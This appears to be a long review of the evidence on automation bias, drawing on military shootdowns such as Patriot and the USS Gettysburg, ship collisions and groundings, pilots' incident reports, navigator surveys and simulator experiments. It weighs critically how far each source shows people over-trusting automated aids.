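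The role given to Patriot's operators was badly suited to the task. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly and enemy aircraft mix and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against ballistic missiles that moved too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, and its apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it. Operators became monitors who might watch uneventful screens for hours and then have to understand a confusing situation immediately. Hawley regards this as an unreasonable demand on anyone.

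The Army's culture made things worse by teaching crews to trust the system without question, and Hawley says that the Army reduced their training and experience after 1991. Air and missile defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice, he says, officials could treat the requirement as met if a person was at the controls. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person's approval, and that person approved the wrong target.

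Training consisted largely of drills. Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly, which did not show whether they could recognise a wrong classification. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on rote practice over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

He had drafted a paper warning the Army about these problems in 1992, so his explanation is not only hindsight. But the paper was not published until 2005, and he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error automation will cause much better than their number or timing. The RAF board also found that crews were taught to trust the system, though the two countries' inquiries shared information. Neither inquiry compared these crews with crews taught differently. The evidence for a culture of trust is therefore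 good, but it is less certain how much that culture contributed to either shootdown.

### What the Army changed

The standby arrangement had been a poor safeguard, and the Army replaced it with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must explicitly consent before the system fires. It also added oversight of engagement decisions and included events like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how.

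Hawley thinks these changes did not go far enough. His team and the Army's air defence school developed a demonstration course based on deliberate practice, with expert operators as instructors. He describes the results as positive but gives no figures. The Army made the training equipment available to units but did not restructure its training around the method. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In his Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

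By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but training courses were still not much longer. Hawley says, without giving a number, that incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Even so, the tests are more informative than the lack of further shootdowns in the 2003 campaign, because after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles. In 2017 the Air Force still controlled their engagements.

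### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare the Navy's Aegis system with the Army's Patriot to argue that an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely. Both systems can identify radar tracks, recommend targets and fire automatically unless someone intervenes. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track and taught them that parts of the system could fail.

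The evidence for the Navy's attitude is thinner than the evidence for the Army's. Much of it comes from one 1991 training manual, which cannot show what sailors did at sea. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells sailors to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado. Another passage that Kahn and colleagues cite tells sailors to train hard until their actions become "almost second nature", which does not encourage them to doubt the system.

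The two services also had different jobs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was working on its own, with poor communications, and its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. An Aegis ship has a larger team and more ways to consult others. The comparison makes an organisational explanation plausible, because the services used similar machines differently. But it cannot separate the effects of policy and mission, and it includes no error rates for either service.

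### The Vincennes

In the best-known Aegis accident, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The system's altitude data showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter.

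The crew would have done better to accept what Aegis displayed, so this was not automation bias. They seem to have misread the system, and the evidence does not show that they distrusted it, although Kahn and colleagues count this as a case of distrust. The Navy's investigators blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misinterpret evidence that does not fit. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

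One proposed explanation makes the contrast with Patriot less clear. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and during the encounter it may have automatically changed the airliner's number and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. Both explanations depend on how Aegis presented its data, and neither requires a general attitude towards automation.

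### The Gettysburg

A more recent Aegis case resembles the Patriot shootdowns more closely. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile struck and survived. The second missile passed just behind the other jet.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share information, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first jet for one of the cruise missiles that Houthi forces had been firing at the ships.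 After the first report of firing, the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

According to The Washington Times (2025), a new team had taken over without knowing that IFF was faulty, although they should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. If so, they treated the lack of an IFF reply as meaningful when it was not. This looks like automation bias, because a wrong indication outweighed other evidence on board. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days working with the carrier's group. The investigators still judged that the captain's decision was wrong given the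 information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

The 1991 manual warned that IFF might fail, but 33 years later a Navy crew assumed that it was working, which counts against a simple contrast between a trusting Army and a sceptical Navy. The crew's mistake also suggests a practical limit to scepticism, since operators who know that equipment can fail may still rely on it if nobody tells them that it failed an hour ago.

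The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown, released in December 2025, concerns an established weapons system, and the evidence about newer AI tools is of a different kind. Reports allege that Israeli analysts approved Lavender's targets in seconds, but they don't measure how often the analysts accepted its errors. Predictions that military AI will repeat the failures of Patriot and Aegis are reasonable but not yet confirmed. Experiments with simulated battlefield aids can directly measure how often people accept wrong advice, because the experimenters know which advice is wrong.

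### Software design and the John S. McCain

Ding, a political scientist, argues that many military accidents begin when officials write a system's requirements and contractors build it, so explanations based on crews and their organisations start too late. The usual method, known as the waterfall model, goes through specification, design, development and testing in order. The people who will use the system often try it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. They may then receive confusing displays or have to work around known faults.

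The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode. In that mode different stations could take control of the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled the thrust of each propeller. The ship turned suddenly to port, into the tanker's path. The crew used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, so they could not feel the throttle settings by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that this design had made the crew's errors more likely.

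The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists about modernising the system. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The ship's crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, and the captain had become used to the backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. Ding accepts that better training or decisions could have reduced the danger. The crew lost track of who was controlling the ship. They did not accept wrong advice or wait for an alert, so the collision isn't evidence of automation bias.

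The design of Aegis also supports his argument. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which was developing the system, urged the company to display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The display the Navy received did not show this, so operators had to compare readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. An official audit of the system's testing found that crews could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. The interviews for the audit were completed before the Vincennes accident, so its criticisms cannot be the product of hindsight about the shootdown. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found problems across its fleet with how IFF worked alongside other systems, and The War Zone reports that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

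But if most military software was developed this way, so were systems that had no serious accidents, and Ding's three accidents cannot show how much the method raises the risk. His comparison case is planning software that the US Air Force used in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious fault within 12 hours. This is evidence that users' feedback helps developers repair software quickly. The case is less relevant to whether a crew will catch a wrong target, and Ding acknowledges that it concerns a single mission.

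Hawley also criticises the waterfall model, and Ding relies on him for much of the Patriot case, so their accounts overlap. They differ mainly over what better operators could have achieved. Hawley considers expertise essential, while Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The Tornado case supports both of them. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Teaching crews about it would have given them a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, though they would still have had only a minute to act. Narrower classification criteria, which the RAF board recommended, might have kept the symbol from appearing.

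## Incident reports, surveys and observation of working crews

Errors that crews catch in time do not lead to accident investigations, but crews may describe them in confidential reports. Crews may also answer questionnaires about their work or let observers watch them do it. These sources cover near misses and ordinary flights and voyages, and they record what crews think of their equipment when no inquiry is judging them.

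### Pilots' reports to NASA

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report events they consider unsafe. NASA's analysts remove the names and code each report by type of event and apparent causes so researchers can search the collection.

Complacency is one of the causes they can code. Charles Billings and colleagues defined it in 1976 as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance because the person wrongly assumes that all is well. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010), a non-profit body, noted that NASA's bulletin *Callback* has also defined it as a state of "self-satisfaction". The Foundation itself describes automation complacency more in terms of behaviour, as a pilot trusting the automation too much and then failing to supervise it. Both definitions are hard to apply to a written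 report, because the analyst usually has one person's account and must infer from it how that person felt or how closely they were watching.

In 1994 Mosier and colleagues examined ASRS incidents that suggested over-reliance on automation, and judged that 77 per cent of them involved a probable failure of vigilance. Because the sample included only incidents already suspected of over-reliance, this figure does not show how often pilots of automated aircraft stop monitoring in normal flying. The judgements of over-reliance and failed vigilance also overlap, since over-reliance is usually suspected because a pilot has missed something. The analysis does suggest that working pilots have lapses like those in the accident record.

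Gerbert and Kemmler reached a similar conclusion after 1,448 German aviators completed anonymous questionnaires about automation-related incidents. They found that failure of vigilance contributed most to human error. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to look good, but the answers still depend on what people noticed and remembered.

Other researchers have analysed incidents without focusing on automation. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, cites work by Jones and Endsley, who classified the errors in crews' understanding of their situation in 143 ASRS incidents from January 1986 to May 1992. The most common error was failing to monitor available information. Such a lapse in an automated cockpit may have little to do with the automation, because pilots also fail to monitor each other. The NTSB reviewed 37 airline accidents that it attributed mainly to crew error and concluded that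 failure to monitor or challenge the pilot flying had contributed to 31.

In 1996 an FAA team reviewed accident and incident reports, looking more directly at cockpit design. According to MITRE, incorrect settings accounted for 28 per cent of the reports and were a primary factor in three quarters of those cases. The team linked them to poor monitoring because an unnoticed wrong entry can cause worse trouble later, as the mistyped take-off weight did at Melbourne. In such a case the computer is correctly following the crew's entry, so the useful check is to compare that entry with its source document.

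Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, used ASRS reports to study how people caught errors before they led to accidents. She distinguished slips (carrying out the right intention wrongly), lapses (failing to do something required) and mistakes (having the wrong intention). Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes. Pilots had difficulty detecting these in their own work, and in most cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. Many lapses followed distractions or competing demands on the pilot's attention, which do not necessarily involve an automated aid.

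The reporting system may exaggerate the controllers' part in this. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, so pilots have a strong reason to report an altitude error that a controller has noticed and less reason to report one they corrected alone. Alexander gives a similar explanation for the small number of slips, which pilots seem to correct before there is anything worth reporting. She also left out deliberate violations, so her results exclude any pilot who knowingly skipped a check.

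Voluntary reports cannot show how often an error occurs, because nobody knows how many flights involved the same error without a report. A rise in the number of reports may only mean that more pilots are willing to write them. Reports also miss cases of automation bias in which a pilot accepted a wrong output, came to no harm and never noticed the error. Analysts know how each event ended, so hindsight can affect how they code the reports, as it does accident investigators' judgements.

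NASA has sometimes asked follow-up questions of people who submitted incident reports. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes two series of questions to pilots of automated aircraft, on subjects that included complacency, situational awareness and the safety of two-person crews. Such follow-up can fill gaps in a narrative, but it reaches only pilots who had already chosen to submit a report.

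### Captains' opinions and observers in the cockpit

In 1981 Earl Wiener reported on a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half of whom named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. They were giving an opinion about accidents in general, and so mostly about other pilots, and they answered before the first airliners with an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS) entered service in 1982. The survey shows that complacency worried the profession early, but it did not measure how carefully the captains monitored their own aircraft.

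In a 1999 paper, Ken Funk and colleagues listed the concerns that pilots, researchers and others had raised about cockpit automation, then gathered evidence for and against each from accident and incident reports, surveys and experiments. Overconfidence in automation and pilots' inadequate understanding of it were among the better-supported concerns. Counting contrary evidence is better than only collecting examples. But the combined evidence still has the faults of its sources, and a concern can gain support simply because investigators and pilots already believe in it.

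Observation can show how often errors occur, which voluntary reports cannot because they lack a count of all flights. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on routine flights and records the crew's errors and how the crew handles them, under a promise of confidentiality. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a joint FAA and industry working group, drew on such audits and on accident and incident reports. It concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene, but that they also frequently deal with risks before any harm results.

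An observer can see that a pilot left out a required callout, but not always what the pilot was paying attention to. Crews may also check more carefully when they are being watched. Automated aids in airliners are right so often that an observer could watch a great many flights without seeing a crew receive wrong advice. Audits are therefore much better at showing whether crews follow monitoring procedures than whether they would catch a serious error by the aid.

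### How ships' officers use electronic charts

The British and Danish accident investigators went aboard ships to see whether what they had learned from groundings was true of shipping in general. Between February and July 2018, they made observations on voyages by 31 ships of various types in European waters (MAIB, *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*, 2021). They also held semi-structured interviews with 155 ECDIS users, covering set topics but following up on answers where useful.

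The users all agreed that seeing the ship's position continuously on the chart greatly improved safety. They found the automatic warnings much less useful. In a joint statement in *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two organisations, Hilduberg and Moll (2021), report that most of the warning functions were hard to use and not fine enough for the confined waters where ships take pilots. The resulting false alarms reduced the officers' confidence, and most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

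Switching off an alarm is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because an officer who has done so cannot reasonably take its silence as a sign of safety. Yet the same officers valued the displayed position highly, so people can trust one function of a machine while dismissing another. This combination is dangerous when the position is right but the planned route crosses a sandbank, as with Ovit, because the alarm is one of the few parts of the system that could warn the officer.

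Better settings would have reduced the false alarms. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's full study, *ECDIS Application and Usability*, describes an ideal user who understands the whole system and keeps adjusting it as the waters change, but the investigators rarely met one. Hilduberg and Moll write that many watchkeepers had a limited understanding of the system and mostly used it only as far as they felt necessary.

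The officers disagreed about how difficult the system was. McPherson, who covered the study for the seafarers' union Nautilus International, quotes a bulk carrier's master who found the menus easy "unless you don't know where to find something" and a container ship's second officer who thought the system simpler than any computer game. A union official told her that cadets spend weeks on traditional navigation and finish with a week-long ECDIS course.

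McPherson reports that nearly all users whose system could lay the radar picture over the chart considered this the quickest and easiest way to check the ship's position. If the radar echo of a headland does not fall on the charted headland, something is wrong. Some users complained that port inspectors did not always accept the overlay as a proper check. These officers may end up doing one check for the inspector and another for themselves.

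The study provides less evidence on how often officers checked ECDIS positions by other means. Users told the investigators that the main benefit of ECDIS was that it saved them time plotting positions by hand. In a passage quoted by the trade news service Seatrade Maritime, the investigators write that officers "presumably" spent this time on better watchkeeping, including lookout and verifying the position by other means. Automation bias would be a failure to do this, so the presumption leaves open whether officers showed it.

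The phrase "most operators" also gives no percentage, and it combines people who disabled alarms with people who ignored them. Maritime Cyprus, a shipping news site, notes in its summary of the findings that practice varied with the type of ship, its trade and where it sailed. The results from 31 ships in European waters may not apply to the rest of the world's fleet. Of the evidence here, they still come closest to showing normal navigation, because nobody chose the ships for having run aground.

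### Questionnaires to navigators

Kristić, Žuškin and colleagues, in *Overreliance on ECDIS Technology* (2021), asked navigators about errors in the position on their charts. They first gave out the questionnaire at ECDIS courses in 2014 and collected answers internationally until 2018. The analysis covers only the 208 of 350 respondents who were masters, officers or cadets and actively used ECDIS. The paper does not report how many people declined to answer.

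The first question was whether the respondent had encountered a position error or any other problem with the position display. Thirty-seven per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no; the others gave no clear answer. Kristić and colleagues treat every "yes" as a serious near miss, but the question was too broad to support that reading. Of the 23 people who named a cause, nine blamed the chart's accuracy or its coordinate system and eight blamed a lost GPS signal. An ECDIS must sound an alarm when it loses the signal, so some of those eight may have learned of the problem from the alarm rather than from their own checks.

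Seventeen people described how they had recognised the error. Nine had used radar, and the others did not make their method clear. No one clearly said they had noticed it by looking out of the window. But when asked for the best way to confirm what ECDIS displays, 31.7 per cent of respondents chose radar, 30.8 per cent visual observation and 30.8 per cent both. Kristić and colleagues suggest that some people chose visual observation because seafarers regard it as the proper answer. About three respondents named GPS, which normally supplies the position that needs checking.

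They also point out that checking GPS means testing a good source against worse ones. GPS is normally accurate to within 5 to 10 metres, far better than a radar or visual fix under normal conditions, so small disagreements will usually come from errors in the radar or visual fix. An officer who learns this may be slower to suspect GPS when the disagreement is large, much as the operators at Three Mile Island discounted a hot pipe because it was usually hot.

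An officer who failed to notice a wrong position would have answered "no", just like one whose display had always been right. The 37 per cent therefore reflects only errors that officers caught, and the questionnaire could not measure how many they missed. The second question also did not measure how often officers used the method they recommended. Kristić and colleagues infer from the number who chose more than one method that navigational skills have not yet declined. That does not follow, because officers who know the right check may still not make it during a quiet night watch.

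Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues raised over-reliance directly in a later questionnaire, reported in *From Paper to Digital* (2025). They collected answers between December 2021 and December 2022 through shipping agencies, LinkedIn and respondents who passed the form on. Of the 203 respondents, 154 were active seafarers, and 64 per cent of these had at least ten years' service. This method reaches people at sea who are otherwise hard to contact, but it gives no response rate and may favour those with strong views.

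In the survey by Hasanspahić and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents agreed that modern navigation had reduced situational awareness and made them over-rely on electronic aids, 31 per cent were neutral and 31 per cent disagreed. Hasanspahić and colleagues later write that most respondents held this view, but 38 per cent is a minority. The question also combined two claims, so respondents who accepted only one could not answer accurately. Far more, 84 per cent, agreed that ECDIS had contributed to safety, and 3 per cent disagreed. Both opinions can be right, since a system may prevent many errors while making its users worse at catching the rest.

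Earlier surveys had found the same worry. Asyali surveyed 230 Turkish officers and masters between 2008 and 2011, and the danger of over-reliance was one of their main objections to ECDIS. None of these surveys measures reliance itself, and officers who worry about trusting the screen may check it more often than those who don't.

Self-assessment is also a poor guide to skill. Hasanspahić and colleagues asked whether respondents knew ECDIS well enough to use it "proficiently and flawlessly", and the median answer was the highest on a five-point scale. The British and Danish investigators, after watching and interviewing officers, concluded that many had only a limited understanding of it. The two studies covered different people at different times, so the contrast is only suggestive. But the survey's other results also give some reason to doubt the self-assessments. Although 93 per cent said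 their company had a procedure for setting the safety contour, respondents reported various methods for working it out, and Hasanspahić and colleagues thought that not all were necessarily safe.

### Counting errors in groundings

*De vanligaste handhavandefel av ECDIS* ("The most common operating errors of ECDIS"), a student thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (Frisk and Friberg, 2024), counted the errors in groundings. Frisk and Friberg searched a European database of 1,386 completed accident reports for groundings between 2011 and 2021 of passenger and merchant ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, where an error in using ECDIS had caused or contributed to the accident. They found twelve, including the groundings of Ovit and Muros.

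The twelve reports contained 39 errors, between one and five per grounding. In nine cases the audible alarm was off or broken and the crew knew it. Five errors were unsuitable alarm limits, and four were a master's failure to check the route. Only two were failures to monitor the display actively. Most of the others were in how crews had planned the route or set up the system, and such errors can cause a grounding even when nobody trusts the system too much.

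Frisk and Friberg left out groundings with no ECDIS error, so the average could not have been less than one. They also had no comparison group of ships that did not run aground. If most operators disable alarms or ignore alerts, as Hilduberg and Moll report, silent alarms on nine of the twelve grounded ships may just reflect normal practice. The silent alarms may still have made the groundings more likely, but the count cannot show this. Turna and Öztürk, cited by Hasanspahić and colleagues, examined 80 accident reports from 2008 to 2018 and identified ECDIS or its charts as a significant factor in 22. This gives some idea of how often ECDIS is a factor in accidents, but not of how often it fails to prevent them.

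Port inspections can provide evidence even when no accident has happened. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Navigation Safety* (2021) reports that 23 of the 502 ships the authority detained between 2018 and 2020 were held because of ECDIS deficiencies, all linked to officers' unfamiliarity with the system. This is a share of ships detained rather than ships inspected, so it does not show how common such unfamiliarity is. The authority also found inadequate passage planning in seven of 11 groundings it recorded between 2016 and 2020, and poor watchkeeping in three.

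Crews also switch off safeguards unrelated to charts. In 2009, regulators introduced a requirement for a bridge alarm that detects when the officer of the watch is incapacitated. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since then. In 20 of them, the officer was alone on watch in darkness or poor visibility, the alarm was disabled, or both. MAIB combines the two, so the figure does not show how many crews had disabled the alarm.

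### Control rooms and military crews

There is much less public evidence of this kind about plant operators and missile crews. American nuclear operators must report certain significant events to their regulator, which publishes the reports, but these resemble accident reports more than accounts of an ordinary shift. Companies and armed forces also collect reports of near misses but keep many of them confidential. Hawley's remark that errors like those of 2003 continued in tests of Patriot software is one of the few public indications of what happens outside combat.

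A near miss in air defence may also be hard to recognise. A crew that accepts a wrong classification but holds its fire for another reason may never learn that the aircraft was friendly.

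## Simulator experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers

In a simulator, researchers decide when the aid will be wrong, so they can count the unnoticed errors that incident reports and questionnaires miss. They can also present the same fault to people working without the aid, although one of the best-known experiments lacked that comparison.

### Two experiments with students

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked non-pilots to do three tasks at once on a computer: keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel tank levels and monitor engine gauges. Automation dealt with most of the engine faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The automation's share of the faults stayed at either 56 or 88 per cent for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

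Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 per cent. Average reliability cannot explain the gap, because the variable automation handled about 72 per cent of faults overall, between the two constant levels. Poor displays cannot explain it either, because people monitored the gauges well, even with constant automation, when the researchers took away their other two tasks.

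So the participants could see the faults, but when they were busy they left the gauges to automation whose reliability stayed constant. That was complacency, since even the better of the two constant versions missed one fault in eight. The result is a problem for designers, who cannot reasonably make an alerting system unpredictable to keep its users attentive.

The other experiment is Skitka's desktop flight task, which she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for unaided students. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, though they scored better overall.

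These averages cover a wide range of behaviour. According to Skitka, only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23 per cent of those with the aid followed every one. The aid did not free much attention for other work, as students who had it steered no more accurately than the rest and found the session no easier. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

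The students had practised the full task for ten minutes and took part to meet a course requirement, so one could reasonably expect trained pilots to do better.

### Pilots and controllers looking for missed faults

Singh and colleagues (1998) gave pilots a multi-task test like Parasuraman's and found that they too missed failures of the automation they were monitoring. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested instrument-qualified general aviation pilots, who fly light and private aircraft. These pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an EICAS-type automated alerting display than when they monitored the engine themselves.

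Because Galster and Parasuraman also measured monitoring without the aid, their result is evidence that the display caused some of the misses. A pilot who knows what engine gauges mean can still stop reading them once a machine is doing so. Neither experiment shows whether airline crews would do the same, since they are tested more often than private pilots and have a colleague whose job is to monitor.

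Air traffic controllers are a stricter test of professional vigilance, because most of their work is watching. They look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will pass too close together unless someone intervenes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that predicted conflicts. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called free flight, in which pilots choose more of their own routes and controllers have fewer familiar patterns to rely on.

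In the first of their two experiments, the aid worked properly, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid failed to announce a particular conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict when working without the aid. Skitka's students had shown the same pattern of benefit when the aid worked and missed events when it failed to announce them.

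Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded the controllers' eye movements. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. This finding suggests the weak form of automation bias, and accident investigators seldom have such good evidence. But an eye tracker records only where someone is looking. A controller may look straight at two converging symbols and not realize that they will meet, so counting glances cannot always distinguish a failure to look from a failure to notice.

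An experiment with one planted failure gives an imprecise estimate of how often people miss it, because each participant provides only one success or miss. If 10 of 20 controllers missed a conflict, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 27 to 73 per cent. Comparing miss rates with and without the aid is more informative than either rate alone, but the comparison is imprecise for the same reason.

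Researchers still have a good reason to plant few failures. People tend to do worst the first time a previously faultless aid fails, which psychologists call the first-failure effect, and they are on their guard afterwards. A second or third failure would make the percentages steadier, but they would then describe people who already knew the aid could fail, whereas real controllers might work with a good conflict detector for months before it missed anything.

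### Advice that pilots followed

A pilot has nothing to react to when automation fails to give an alert, but must respond when it gives wrong advice. In that case, a written procedure normally lists what to look at first. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) tested whether the form of that procedure affects how much information pilots look at.

With a paper checklist, the crew reads each item and inspects the aircraft's systems to see whether the item applies. An electronic checklist can sense the systems and mark items as done. In a simulation, crews faced engine trouble with conflicting signs, and the automatic checklist pointed them to the wrong engine. Three quarters of the crews using it shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of the crews using paper.

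Studies of commission errors usually lack a comparison group, but the paper group provides one here. A quarter of its crews chose the wrong engine without any automated advice, so the automatic checklist can account for at most 50 of the 75 percentage points in the other group. But these percentages could come from groups of only four crews each, with three crews choosing wrongly in one group and one in the other. With groups that small, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would give a probability of about 49 per cent that a gap at least this wide would arise by chance. The direction of the result is plausible, and later work supports it, but 75 and 25 per cent are much too rough to use as estimates.

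In the same study, Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic discourages people from gathering information, whether the crew memorises the steps or has the checklist show the state of the system. A memorised drill involves no computer, so the harm may come from anything that lets a crew respond to the first sign of trouble without looking further, and an automatic checklist is only one example.

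In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found a similar problem in route planning, where pilots had more time than in these engine scenarios. They gave airline pilots different versions of a computer tool for finding a way round bad weather. In one version, the pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences, such as fuel use. In a more automated version, the computer proposed a route.

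In one scenario, the computer proposed a poor route because it did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to sketch their own, even though they could see the same weather and were competent to judge it. A ready-made answer apparently gave them less reason to look for alternatives. The evidence of error is less clear-cut here than with an engine, because a route can be worse than another without being wrong, and the researchers decided which routes were poor.

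### The false engine fire

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested 25 pilots of highly automated airliners. The pilots flew alone, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At certain points the automation loaded or carried out an instruction wrongly without alerting them, so they could discover the error only by looking at other displays. The pilots missed 55 per cent of these failures. Some knew they would have to justify their performance afterwards, but this made no significant difference.

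The pilots' 55 per cent is not comparable with the students' 41 per cent, because the tasks were different and the planted failures may have been harder to see. The study also had no comparison group of pilots working without automation. Some of these errors might have occurred anyway, since a pilot who sets a radio frequency by hand can set the wrong one and fail to notice. The study still shows that years of airline experience were not enough to make pilots check reliably for errors that the automation did not flag.

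In the experiment's best-known event, the alerting display showed an engine fire warning when there was no fire, and the other engine indications stayed normal. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reports that the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Every pilot shut the engine down, though Aviation Today says "virtually all" did. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

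The small sample does little to weaken this result. If around 20 pilots all respond to the same event in the same way, then very probably at most a small minority of similar pilots would have responded differently. It is less certain that pilots would respond the same way to a different false alert, or to the same alert in a real aircraft.

In interviews after the flights, 67 per cent of the pilots recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been present. Mosier and colleagues called this phantom memory, and it appeared again in a later experiment with two-person crews.

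These false memories weaken some of the other evidence about automation bias. In an incident report, a pilot may sincerely describe a check he or she never made, or a confirming sign that never appeared. A witness whose account doesn't match the recorded data isn't necessarily lying. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty, for example, may have believed that he had compared the two receivers.

An order to check for a second sign can work on pilots who knowingly skip the check, but pilots who falsely remember checking will think they have already obeyed it. It is less clear when these false memories formed. The pilots may have believed at the moment of shutdown that they had seen a second sign, or they may have reasoned afterwards that they would not have shut down an engine without confirmation and so must have had some. An interview at the end of a flight cannot show which happened, but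 in either case the pilots overestimate how well they checked.

### Whether shutting down the engine was reasonable

The pilots arguably did the right thing. An engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while an airliner can fly and land with one engine shut down. A fire warning therefore calls for an immediate response. If the warning is probably correct, the safest course may be to act on it at once and accept a few needless shutdowns.

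If leaving a burning engine running is 20 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one, shutting down has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of a real fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but any large ratio gives a low threshold. A pilot can therefore think an alert is probably false and still be right to act on it.

The calculation applies to someone who has to decide on the alert alone. These pilots had other indicators, which they could check in seconds. If those were all normal, the probability of a fire would fall, perhaps far enough to change the decision. A needless shutdown can also be dangerous. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 mistakenly shut down the working engine after the other was damaged, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Their error did not come from an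 automated recommendation, but it shows how much can depend on identifying the right engine. AVweb's *Tricked by a Transient*, an article for pilots, argues in general terms that acting on an assumption can turn a false warning into a real emergency.

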